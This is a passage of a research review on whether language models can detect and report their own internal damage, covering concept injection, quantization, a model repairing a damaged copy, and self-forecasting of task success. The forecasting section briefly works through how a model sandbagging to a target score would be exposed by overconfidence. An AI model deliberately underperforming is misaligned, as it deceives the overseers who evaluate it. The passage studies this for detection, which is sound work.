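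Two groups of heads produced these answers. The first, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, mainly controlled whether the models reported a position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run, the models mostly answered "none", even though the position was still available in later layers. The second group, one or two "router heads" in a later layer, mainly selected which position to report. The researchers then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%.

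The size of a disturbance was a poor guide to whether a model reported it. Concepts that the models located well caused changes at most 1.22 times larger than those caused by concepts they located badly, but the changes were up to 3.85 times more strongly aligned with what the gate heads detect. A severe fault could therefore go unreported if it changed the activations in a way that these heads don't detect.

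The false alarm rate depended on details that should have been irrelevant. On undisturbed trials, the Llama model wrongly reported a position 3% of the time when the labels were the letters A to J in order, and 87% of the time when they were digits in shuffled order. The models' accuracy was also below chance when the disturbance was a random direction of the same size as the concepts. Differences in method may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the success on Gaussian noise. The researchers disturbed a single token at one layer, using the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed whole sentences, usually at every layer.

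### Disputes over what a "yes" means

An injection may make a model more likely to say "yes" whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance*. When they measured detection by the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no", the model detected up to 97.3% of injections. But the same injections had the same effect on control questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the strongest setting, the score for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

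To get around the model's bias towards "yes", they asked questions where that bias doesn't help. When the model had to say which of ten sentences contained the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When it had to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it reached 83%, against 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in later layers. The model seems to need several layers after a disturbance to turn it into an answer.

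The bias doesn't explain every "yes" in larger models. Lindsey asked the Claude models similar control questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, and injected the difference between the two concepts and then the opposite of that difference. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs, which couldn't happen if detection meant only a push along a single "yes" direction.

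Lederman and Mahowald found that the bias can also depend on the kind of question. At many layers, Qwen3-235B said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections at a higher rate at that layer, so some real detection remained. But an operator who tested only simple factual questions would have missed the bias.

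In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used the ten-sentence task to both train and test models. They injected concepts into a model's activations and trained it to give the number of the affected sentence. The table averages accuracy over many layers and injection strengths, so the 8-billion-weight Llama starts far below its best result of 88%.

| Llama model | Locating the sentence, before training | After training | Comparing strengths, before training | After training |
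|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 billion weights | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion weights | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The training clearly taught the models to locate injections. The paper describes their gains in comparing injection strengths, which they weren't trained to do, as a sign of a more general skill. But after the training, the models did no better than guessing at that task on average, although they reached 100% in some settings. Training on random noise instead of concepts raised the smallest model only to 14.9% and didn't help the other two, so the method can't yet teach models to detect meaningless faults.

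The paper also contradicts itself on the bias towards "yes". The main text treats the correlation of 0.999 as proof that the yes-or-no test doesn't work in a small model. An appendix reports the same correlation for a similar control, but concludes that the model was really sensitive to the injection. The main text is right, because if an injection affects the answers to both questions equally, those answers can't show that the model detected it.

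In Ferrara's study, the 7- and 8-billion-weight models learned to report the injected emotions on every held-out task, but when they met states that were not in their training, they often answered "nothing" or named a similar state they had learned. An operator who trained a model to report one kind of damage would therefore need to check its reports on every other kind.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an altered state from an unusual one. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt said "You are obsessed with X" and told the model to relate everything to X. When the only options were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections well, often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed close to chance and mostly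 chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no disturbance". Gemma-3-27B also detected real injections but failed to distinguish them from these prompts. An operator would therefore need to try the same prompt on an undamaged copy before trusting a model's report of a disturbance.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. In its ten-token task, the models rarely picked a position where only the text was odd, because the experimenters had printed the concept word there and injected nothing. Singh and colleagues want evidence of something stronger, a separate process that represents the model's own states as states, and they note that even success in their three-option test wouldn't prove it.

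Models may also notice a change but make up what it was. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B. When the model detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases, whatever the injected concept was. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones often came much later. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt hardly changed detection, but for injections at later layers, it made the model mention the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that continued injection supplies the right word. They still call this introspection, and compare it to people who sense that something has influenced them but make up the explanation.

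The dropout and noise results are the best evidence that some models can detect a little more than the presence of a disturbance. Dropout and noise don't steer a model towards any particular word, and the control labels make a hidden preference unlikely. But only two of eight models did this without examples, and they had just two options to choose from. Operators should give a model's diagnosis much less weight than its report that something is wrong.

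### From one sentence to lasting damage

The closest real-world equivalent to these experiments is a temporary hardware fault that corrupts part of one request. In both cases, most of the model's computation is normal, including its processing of the operator's question. The match is still rough, because Zheng and colleagues' faulty GPU made errors smaller than 0.001, and only for certain values, while Fornasiere and colleagues applied noise to every number they disturbed. Even then, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 had no effect on the answers of Mistral-Small-24B, which responded to weaker noise than any other model.

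Lasting damage, such as a permanent change to the weights, affects every token alike, whereas a disturbed sentence stands out from the undisturbed text around it. Nobody has shown that models would detect the same disturbance without that contrast, but they might. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that models track how far activations stray from their usual range. If so, the later layers would have learned that range in training, before any damage, and a lasting shift could still register as unusual unless the damage also changed those layers.

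The damage could also reach the gates and heads that produce the report. Ferrara came closest to testing this by keeping the pain direction active while the model read the question and wrote its answer. At about the strength that changed behaviour in earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, they often failed to follow the required answer format and wrote emotional prose. They also named pain about as often when Ferrara asked them to judge a neutral passage by someone else, so the injection was affecting their judgement generally. A model with lasting damage could likewise describe a fault in whatever it reads.

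## Whether a language model knows its weights were compressed

Quantization changes a model's weights permanently, unlike the temporary noise that some models could detect. Izawa and colleagues tested whether models can report this change. They compressed each of four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) to 8 bits and to 4 bits with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding.

### Asking the models directly

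The researchers asked every version whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They wrote each question in 240 ways, varying the wording and the order of the options, because a model may favour an option based on its position. In the two yes-or-no questions, they told the model that both answers were equally likely. The model had to begin its reply with the letter of an option, without reasoning first. It answered each variant three times, for a total of 720 answers per question for each version.

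Neither the compressed models nor the 16-bit originals reliably reported whether they were quantized, so the useful measure is whether compression changed their answers. Compression to 8 bits made no meaningful difference. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B changed little, and the answers varied widely between compression methods. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing from an answer of "quantized", because the original models give the same answer about as often.

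Izawa and colleagues think that severe loss of performance, not awareness of a deficit, probably caused the variation at 4 bits. Their benchmark scores fit this explanation badly. Qwen3-8B's answers shifted at 4 bits even though it lost an average of only 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.6 points and gave much the same answers as before. A small change in the weights might be enough to make some models choose one option more often.

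The researchers then had each model answer a benchmark question before asking it about its condition, and left the answer in the conversation as evidence. This brought no consistent improvement.

These results cover models with 8 to 32 billion weights that had no chance to reason before answering, so larger models that reason first might do better. Post-training may also teach models to deny a change they could otherwise report, as it did with injected concepts in Gemma.

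### A clear trace inside, almost none in the text

The models could fail because compression leaves no trace, or because it leaves one that they can't turn into an answer. Izawa and colleagues used linear probes to separate these explanations, with 3,000 questions and the GPTQ versions of each model.

The first experiment tested whether compression leaves a trace in the text a model writes. The 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions answered the questions, the uncompressed model read all the answers, and a probe on its activations classified each answer by the version that had written it. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For Gemma, it correctly classified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, 36.7% of the 16-bit answers and 29.8% of the 8-bit answers.

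To look for an internal trace of compression, the researchers had all three versions read the same questions and trained a probe on the activations at the last token. The probe did no better than chance before the first compressed layer. Its accuracy was almost 100% immediately after that layer, then fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. The direction of the activations alone worked as well as the full activations, but their size alone gave at most about 60% accuracy. An alarm triggered by unusually large activations would therefore detect compression poorly.

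A small calculation shows why such a trace is easy to find. Suppose plain rounding turns the weights 0.237 and −0.412 into 0.2 and −0.4. The rounding errors are −0.037 and +0.012. If the inputs to these weights are 2 and 1, their combined output changes by

2 × (−0.037) + 1 × 0.012 = −0.062.

The changes vary with the input, but the two errors stay the same, so the same pattern of errors affects everything the layer computes. The pattern may be especially clear at the last token, because chat prompts usually end with the same marker and each version therefore processes nearly the same input there. Averaging the activations over the whole prompt gave lower accuracy, roughly 70% to 90%.

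The probe had an advantage over the models because it learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A compressed model finished training before its weights were rounded, so it never learned to associate this particular pattern with the words "4-bit".

### Training a model to judge the text

Izawa and colleagues next tried to supply the missing lesson. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. They first trained the uncompressed models to recognise which version had written a text. In some examples the model saw one text and had to name the bit-width behind it. In others it saw two or three answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a given bit-width. Before training, the models were close to guessing. Afterwards they scored as follows:

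| Model | Naming the bit-width of one text | Choosing between two texts | Choosing among three texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.2% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0% | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Expected from guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |

Guessing gives a higher score with two texts than with three, so the researchers also calculated how far each score rises above chance:

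corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

This makes guessing 0 and a perfect score 1. Qwen3-32B gets 0.09 with one text, 0.20 with two and 0.44 with three.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the 4-bit texts. On questions from sources outside the training set, the models identified the 4-bit text among three more than 85% of the time, but identified the 16-bit and 8-bit texts less than half the time. A model that always identified the 4-bit text and guessed between the other two would score 67% overall, not far above the trained models.

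Comparison probably helps because a mistake in a single text may come from a hard question as easily as from a damaged model, and comparing answers to the same question holds the difficulty constant. But a model in service normally has only its own answer, and training helped least in that case. The test also left out some of the hardest and easiest cases, because the researchers discarded questions on which all three versions wrote the same text or any version produced broken or repetitive text.

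### Training a model to read the trace

For the internal trace, Izawa and colleagues attached a single adapter to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model at once. All three versions received identical prompts, which contained a sample question and answer followed by a question about the model's bit-width. The 16-bit model had written every sample answer, so the text held no clue. The training adjusted the adapter's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

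L(θ) = (1/3K) Σₘ Σₚ ℓ(m, p)

ℓ(m, p) = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | xₘ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; Wₚ, θ)

K is the number of prompts, xₘ is one of them, and p is the precision (16, 8 or 4 bits). Wₚ is the fixed weights of the model version at that precision, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of its correct label, such as "4-bit". The function π gives the probability that this version, with the adapter attached, assigns to the next token of the label. The penalty ℓ is zero when the version assigns the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The loss is the average penalty over all prompts and versions.

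An adapter that ignored the differences between the versions would make all three give the same answer. If each label were a single token, the lowest average penalty it could achieve would be log 3, or about 1.10, by giving each label a probability of one third. To get a lower penalty, it has to use the internal trace. A version that gives its correct label a probability of 98% has a penalty of 0.02.

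With the adapter, all four models passed 90% accuracy within 600 training steps on wordings not used in training, and they reached 100% by the end. For two of the models, the researchers also ran a control in which they attached the adapter to three identical 16-bit copies and trained it to call them 16-, 8- and 4-bit. Accuracy never rose above 33%. The untrained models therefore contained information about their precision but had no way to report it.

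The readout worked only for the exact kind of compression in the training set. The researchers had trained the adapter on GPTQ with a group size of 128, meaning that 128 neighbouring weights share one set of levels. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the group size to 64 or 256. With the adapter attached, 8-bit versions made with AWQ or plain rounding always output "16-bit". An adapter trained on both GPTQ and AWQ was perfectly accurate on those two but failed on other compression schemes.

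The group size matters because it changes the rounding errors. When the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 rounds to 0.2. In a smaller group whose weights run from −0.4 to 0.35, the sixteen levels are 0.05 apart and the same weight rounds to 0.25. The error changes from −0.037 to +0.013, so an adapter that has learned the old errors no longer detects them. The size of the errors may also explain the wrong answers at 8 bits. Eight bits provide 256 levels, which makes the errors about 17 times smaller than at 4 bits, so an unfamiliar 8-bit version may resemble the original more than it resembles any other version the adapter was trained on.

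Izawa and colleagues conclude that each quantization method leaves a different trace and that no trace is common to all of them. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because they trained the adapter to tell a few particular versions apart, which didn't require it to learn a general sign of compression even if one exists. They suggest that a model could instead memorise how its activations look before compression and report any departure from that reference. This would resemble the residual checks engineers use on machines, but nobody has shown that the stored reference would survive the compression.

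The adapter also failed on closely related questions. After training, all the models named their bit-width correctly more often, and Qwen3-8B did so more than 80% of the time even when it could see its own earlier answer. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions also said far more often that they were modified or quantized, but so did the 16-bit versions. So a model that has learned to answer "16-bit" may still call itself quantized when asked a related question. The training also made the models' ordinary answers too short and slightly lowered their benchmark scores.

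An operator could use such an adapter to detect an accidental switch between versions they had already prepared and labelled. It would not help with a compression method missing from its training.

### An earlier claim that models can tell

Poon and Xu (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*. They asked Qwen, Mistral, Llama and GPT-3.5 models about their compression and found that many could detect it accurately, especially when the prompt included reference examples.

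Izawa and colleagues object that those examples leaked the labels and that Poon and Xu had no chance-level baseline. Leaked labels can produce high accuracy without any self-knowledge. If the prompt for a 4-bit model contains sample replies in which a model says it is compressed, the 4-bit model can answer correctly by copying them, but the 16-bit version would copy them too and answer incorrectly. High accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because if eight out of ten tested versions are compressed, a model that always answers "compressed" is right 80% of the time.

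The objection about leaked labels doesn't apply to any success the models had without examples. The stronger evidence against that part of the claim comes from Izawa and colleagues, who ran their own test without examples and asked uncompressed versions the same questions. They found no consistent detection in Qwen and Llama models, but they did not test Mistral or GPT-3.5.

### Reports of sampling temperature

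Sampling temperature is another setting that a model can only infer, and researchers disagree about whether any model can report it. Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then told it that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether this was high or low. At a low setting, it answered "relatively low" and cited its recent responses, although this was its first reply in the conversation. At a high setting, it gave no clear answer. In their examples, it answered correctly at both settings only when they had it write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that sentence. Comșa and Shanahan use these exchanges to illustrate a concept and acknowledge that the model's judgement is not always right.

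When Song and colleagues repeated the test, the models' answers depended on the requested style, not the temperature setting. The subject of the sentence had a smaller effect. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. The models' accuracy was no better than chance, even though the researchers measured it only on sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, which should be the easiest to tell apart.

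*In-Context Neurofeedback* cites this work as showing that a different model can infer the temperature from the same prompt and text. That overstates how well the outside observers did, since they were also at chance.

A fair test of privileged access compares a model with another that closely resembles it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran such a test on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than another, then asked it which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model, such as one its developers trained from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage for grammar or for predicting the next word. The 16-bit and 4-bit versions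 of a model are often very similar too, so the same design could test whether a compressed model's answers match its own abilities more closely than they match the original model's abilities.

Models fail to report temperature and compression for different reasons. The serving software applies the temperature after the model's layers have run, so the activations at the first token don't depend on it, and at later tokens the model can infer it only from the text it has already generated. Compression changes the layers themselves and left a very clear trace in the compressed models, whereas a model that can't report its temperature may have no trace to detect.

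### The comparison with anosognosia

Izawa and colleagues borrowed the term anosognosia from neurology, where Joseph Babinski first described the condition in 1914. One form affects people with hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body. These patients may say they can raise the paralysed arm or climb stairs. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, some claim to have made a movement they have just failed to make. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a rate of 10% to 18% among patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke.

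The comparison with anosognosia works best for the gap between the information a system holds and what it reports. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* says that some patients deny their paralysis while their actions show they have registered it. Similarly, a compressed model's condition can be identified from its activations but not from its answers. One theory of anosognosia, which resembles an idea in engineering, is that the brain normally compares intended movements with actual ones, and that this comparison fails in these patients.

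But the patients could judge their own movements before the stroke, whereas the models could not report their precision even before compression. Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that the damage breaks a working monitor in a patient, while a language model probably never developed one. Retraining a patient therefore means restoring an ability, but the adapter had to create one.

Self-observation also works differently for patients and compressed models. Some therapists show patients videos of their own failed movements. The editorial *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* reports that treatments based on error correction and self-observation are more often associated with lasting improvement than treatments that direct attention to the neglected side, though awareness can fluctuate along the way. Reading their own answers did not help the compressed models, probably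 because a video plainly shows that the arm did not move, while a compressed model's text looks much like the original model's.

Doctors also ask a different kind of question. They ask patients what they can do, such as whether they can lift an arm. Izawa and colleagues asked models about the storage format of their weights, which is closer to asking a patient which blood vessel is blocked. Even a healthy person couldn't answer that by introspection. At 8 bits, there was often no impairment to notice, since the average MMLU-Pro scores of three of the four models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

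Neurologists also disagree about the cause of the condition. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists several explanations, including psychological denial, missing sensation from the limb and general cognitive impairment. A model that receives no message about its precision is roughly like a patient who gets no sensation from the limb. The models don't show a counterpart to denial as a defence against distress, at least on this evidence, because the uncompressed models gave much the same answers.

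### An intact model that repairs a damaged copy

A model can also diagnose damage by examining weights as data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 27B to repair a damaged copy of itself. The model doing the repair ran on intact weights throughout, so the damage could not affect its reasoning or statements.

The researchers made the copy by overwriting eight rows of one weight matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of its values. They told the intact model that a fault had corrupted some of the copy's values, but not which ones, where or how. The model could write programs to read and change the copy's weights, and it could run the copy up to 20 times to test a change or record activations. The researchers blocked all training. The session went roughly like this:

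1. The model learned that the copy had solved none of 64 practice problems, and that 29.7% of its answers had run on, repeating themselves, until they hit the length limit.
2. It examined the copy's activations, saw that they grew sharply from layer to layer, and wrongly guessed that the damage was in the earliest layers.
3. It tried several changes based on that guess, and dropped them when its tests showed no improvement.
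4. It divided the largest weight in each output matrix by that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others.
5. It reduced every weight above 15 times the median to that limit, in the damaged matrix and in 19 others, and confirmed with further tests that the copy now solved some problems.

Fan and colleagues then tested the result on 200 new maths problems:

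| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Copy after the model's whole repair | 33.0% |
| Copy with only the change to the damaged matrix | 55.0% |

The model found the right matrix but misjudged the extent of the damage. It wrote that the corruption affected nearly all the layers, when only one matrix was damaged. Its needless changes to the other 19 matrices lowered the repaired copy's score by 22 percentage points. Its tests correctly showed that the repaired copy was better than the damaged one, but not that a smaller repair would have been better still.

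The repair also worked on tasks the model had not used in its tests. On six sets of problems with images, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the original's. This is good evidence that the model had fixed the fault rather than merely adjusting the copy to the practice problems.

There is little evidence on how reliably models can do this, because Fan and colleagues ran only one repair session for each size of model. Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all left their copies at 0%. The 27-billion-weight model could also have opened the file with the original weights, although the researchers report that none of its programs did.

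The damage was also unusually easy to find. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried noise at 20 and 60 times the normal spread, and the copy solved about as many problems as the original. Only the strongest noise broke it. At 20 times the spread, the largest weight in the damaged matrix would be about 140 times the median. That ratio is 162 in one of the undamaged matrices, so the comparison that exposed the fault would have pointed to an undamaged matrix instead.

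Any program that can read the weights can compute the same ratios, so the repairer and the copy need not be the same model. The method is therefore outside inspection, although the paper describes it as a model repairing itself. Similar inspection could answer the question that the compressed models failed. In a 4-bit model, the stored weights within a group take at most 16 different values, so a short program can detect the compression by counting them. A model that ran such a program on its own weights could report its bit-width correctly, but it would be relying on the program's output rather than on its own activations.

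## How well a language model forecasts its own success

A model that can't report its bit-width may still be able to predict which tasks it will fail. To test this, an experimenter asks the model how likely it is to succeed at each task and has it attempt the tasks separately. The experimenter then scores the forecasts for overconfidence (the average forecast minus the success rate) and for discrimination (how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing).

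In most research on confidence, the model reports its confidence after it has answered, when it can look for mistakes in its own text. An operator deciding whether to send the model a task needs a forecast before the model attempts it.

### Forecasts on single tasks

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut collected such forecasts from Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after a positive forecast would be a very costly mistake. They also turned off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasoned first might solve the task before forecasting its success.

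Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose. Claude models also seemed to get better at predicting which tasks they would solve, though most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced, so current models may do better.

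Overconfidence also makes sandbagging harder. Suppose a model targets a score of 50 out of 100 and predicts that it can solve 80 of the questions, so it fails 30 of those 80 on purpose. If it can really solve only 60 of the 80, it will score about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect this shortfall to be large enough to detect in current models.

### Learning from failure

In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts. Each paid $1 for solving a programming task and charged $1 for failing it. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Its earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt included an instruction to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

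The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. On average, half the contracts came from each group, so a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one with perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 such series.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate. Its profits rose even though its discrimination did not improve, because it already ranked the contracts better than chance and could earn more by declining the ones it rated lower. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 gained the most from experience. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

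No model fully corrected its forecasts, and even after eight contracts each still predicted success more than half the time on average. Their decisions were consistent with their forecasts, since each model accepted nearly all the contracts with forecasts above some threshold and declined nearly all the others. The models were also cautious about losses, so a small drop in their forecasts led to many more refusals. Poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

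A degraded model would be in a similar position, because it would succeed less often than it predicted. The experiment suggests that some models would adapt within a few tasks, but only if someone gave them the results. A model that answers users' questions often gets no feedback on whether its answers were right.

### Forecasts during a long task

Experience within a single task helped less. Barkan and colleagues gave ten model configurations 499 real software bugs to fix, with up to 70 tool calls per bug. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

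All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call in four of the ten configurations, all four from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early on and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on bugs they would fix, but it also rose gradually on bugs they wouldn't, and the two groups became harder to separate. Similarly, the agents that forecast their token budgets kept rating failing runs as feasible until late.

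The researchers had expected models that reason before acting to forecast better. Those models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to judge whether its answer is right. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questions from 38 kinds of task, from chess problems to proverb translation. After answering each question, the models rated seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the question took, their ability to answer it, and how pleasant it was.

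Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model improved discrimination by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on task difficulty and model type. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results probably overstates this gain a little. Low effort was the best sign of success on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem added almost nothing.

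The models gave their ratings after answering, so the researchers ran a separate test in which models could decline a question before attempting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of the hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was correct on 32.2% of the questions it attempted. This rose to 35.2% when the prompt told it to consider its confidence first, and to 39.4% when the prompt told it to consider effort. The paper describes substantial gains for all models, but its figures show little change for some. With the effort prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 52.5% to 53.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 27.4% to 27.0%.

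Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings seem to depend on the model as well as on how hard the question looks. If so, a model might give higher ratings after compression, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test a compressed copy of any model.

### Self-knowledge in choices

A model may have learned from its training data what a sensible probability estimate looks like. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided relying on models' statements by adapting tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can refuse a difficult trial.

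In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a simulated teammate, and tries to maximise the team's score. It first sees a record of how the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman had already tested which questions the model could answer. If the model has usable information about its own knowledge, it should keep those questions and delegate the rest.

A model might also delegate any question that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the length of the question, its difficulty for humans and similar cues. The remaining correlation between a model's earlier success and its choice to answer was at most 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly they had spread probability over the answer options in the earlier test. A more even spread is a sign of uncertainty.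 This measure predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Surface cues often predicted the choices at least as well. Some of those cues were misleading, and several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate ever scored higher together than the better of the two would have scored alone. The gain was 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

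Whether a model keeps or delegates a question also depends on tendencies unrelated to its knowledge. OpenAI's models tended to keep too many questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many. An operator therefore can't take a low delegation rate as a sign of high ability. Operators can learn more by comparing which questions a model delegates before and after a suspected fault.

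The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model gets a multiple-choice or short-answer question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and must give a different one. It doesn't see the previous answer, so it can avoid repeating that answer only by working out what it would have been. In a control version, the model is told only that its answer was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, or half.

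The best that any model managed was about half. Some could have reached that level by adding randomness or choosing implausible options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern on both sets of questions that none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for. For example, when GPT-4o changed its answer on factual questions, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the other three options.

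After a fault, an operator would have to repeat the earlier test before using either game. Compression can change a model's answers, so a compressed model might avoid the original model's answer without anticipating anything.

### Training the forecast

Developers can also train a model to judge whether it should attempt a task. This training changes the same weights the model uses to solve the task, so it can alter the ability the model is learning to judge. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured how such training affected both the judgment and the ability in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

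The researchers had each original model attempt every question five times. They labelled a maths question "self-solve" if at least one attempt was right, and a science question "self-solve" if at least three were. They labelled the rest "delegate". They then used four methods to train the model to produce the label before attempting an answer. Three were forms of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce set outputs. These outputs were the label alone, the label after the model's own explanation, or the label after an explanation by a stronger "teacher" model. The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own explanation and decision and received +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

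After training, the researchers retested each model's ability and compared its decisions with what it could now do. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The decision score is macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Decision score, maths | Solving ability kept, maths | Decision score, science | Solving ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
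| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Labels only | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.31 | 20.7% |
| Labels and own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0% | 0.60 | 86.9% |
| Labels and teacher's explanations | 0.64 | 96.4% | 0.64 | 87.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.64 | 101.9% |

After training on labels alone, the six models kept an average of 33.7% of their ability in maths and 19.9% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it and usually led to the best decisions.

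A model can choose to solve about the right proportion of questions and still make poor decisions about individual ones. After training with the teacher's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions itself, and it could solve 81.8%. But it made the right decision on only 79.0% of the questions, compared with 87.8% after reinforcement learning.

The maths label "self-solve" can also apply to problems where a single attempt will probably fail, because a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of getting at least one of five right. An operator who allows only one attempt would need stricter labels.

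In the label-only training, the model's forecasts didn't follow its loss of ability. As Qwen3-4B trained on the science questions, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels, which described its ability before training, while its ability to solve the questions declined. This is partly a result of the method, which rewarded agreement with those labels. After reinforcement learning, the decisions did match the model's current ability, but that ability had hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have followed a decline.

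### Whether confidence falls after compression

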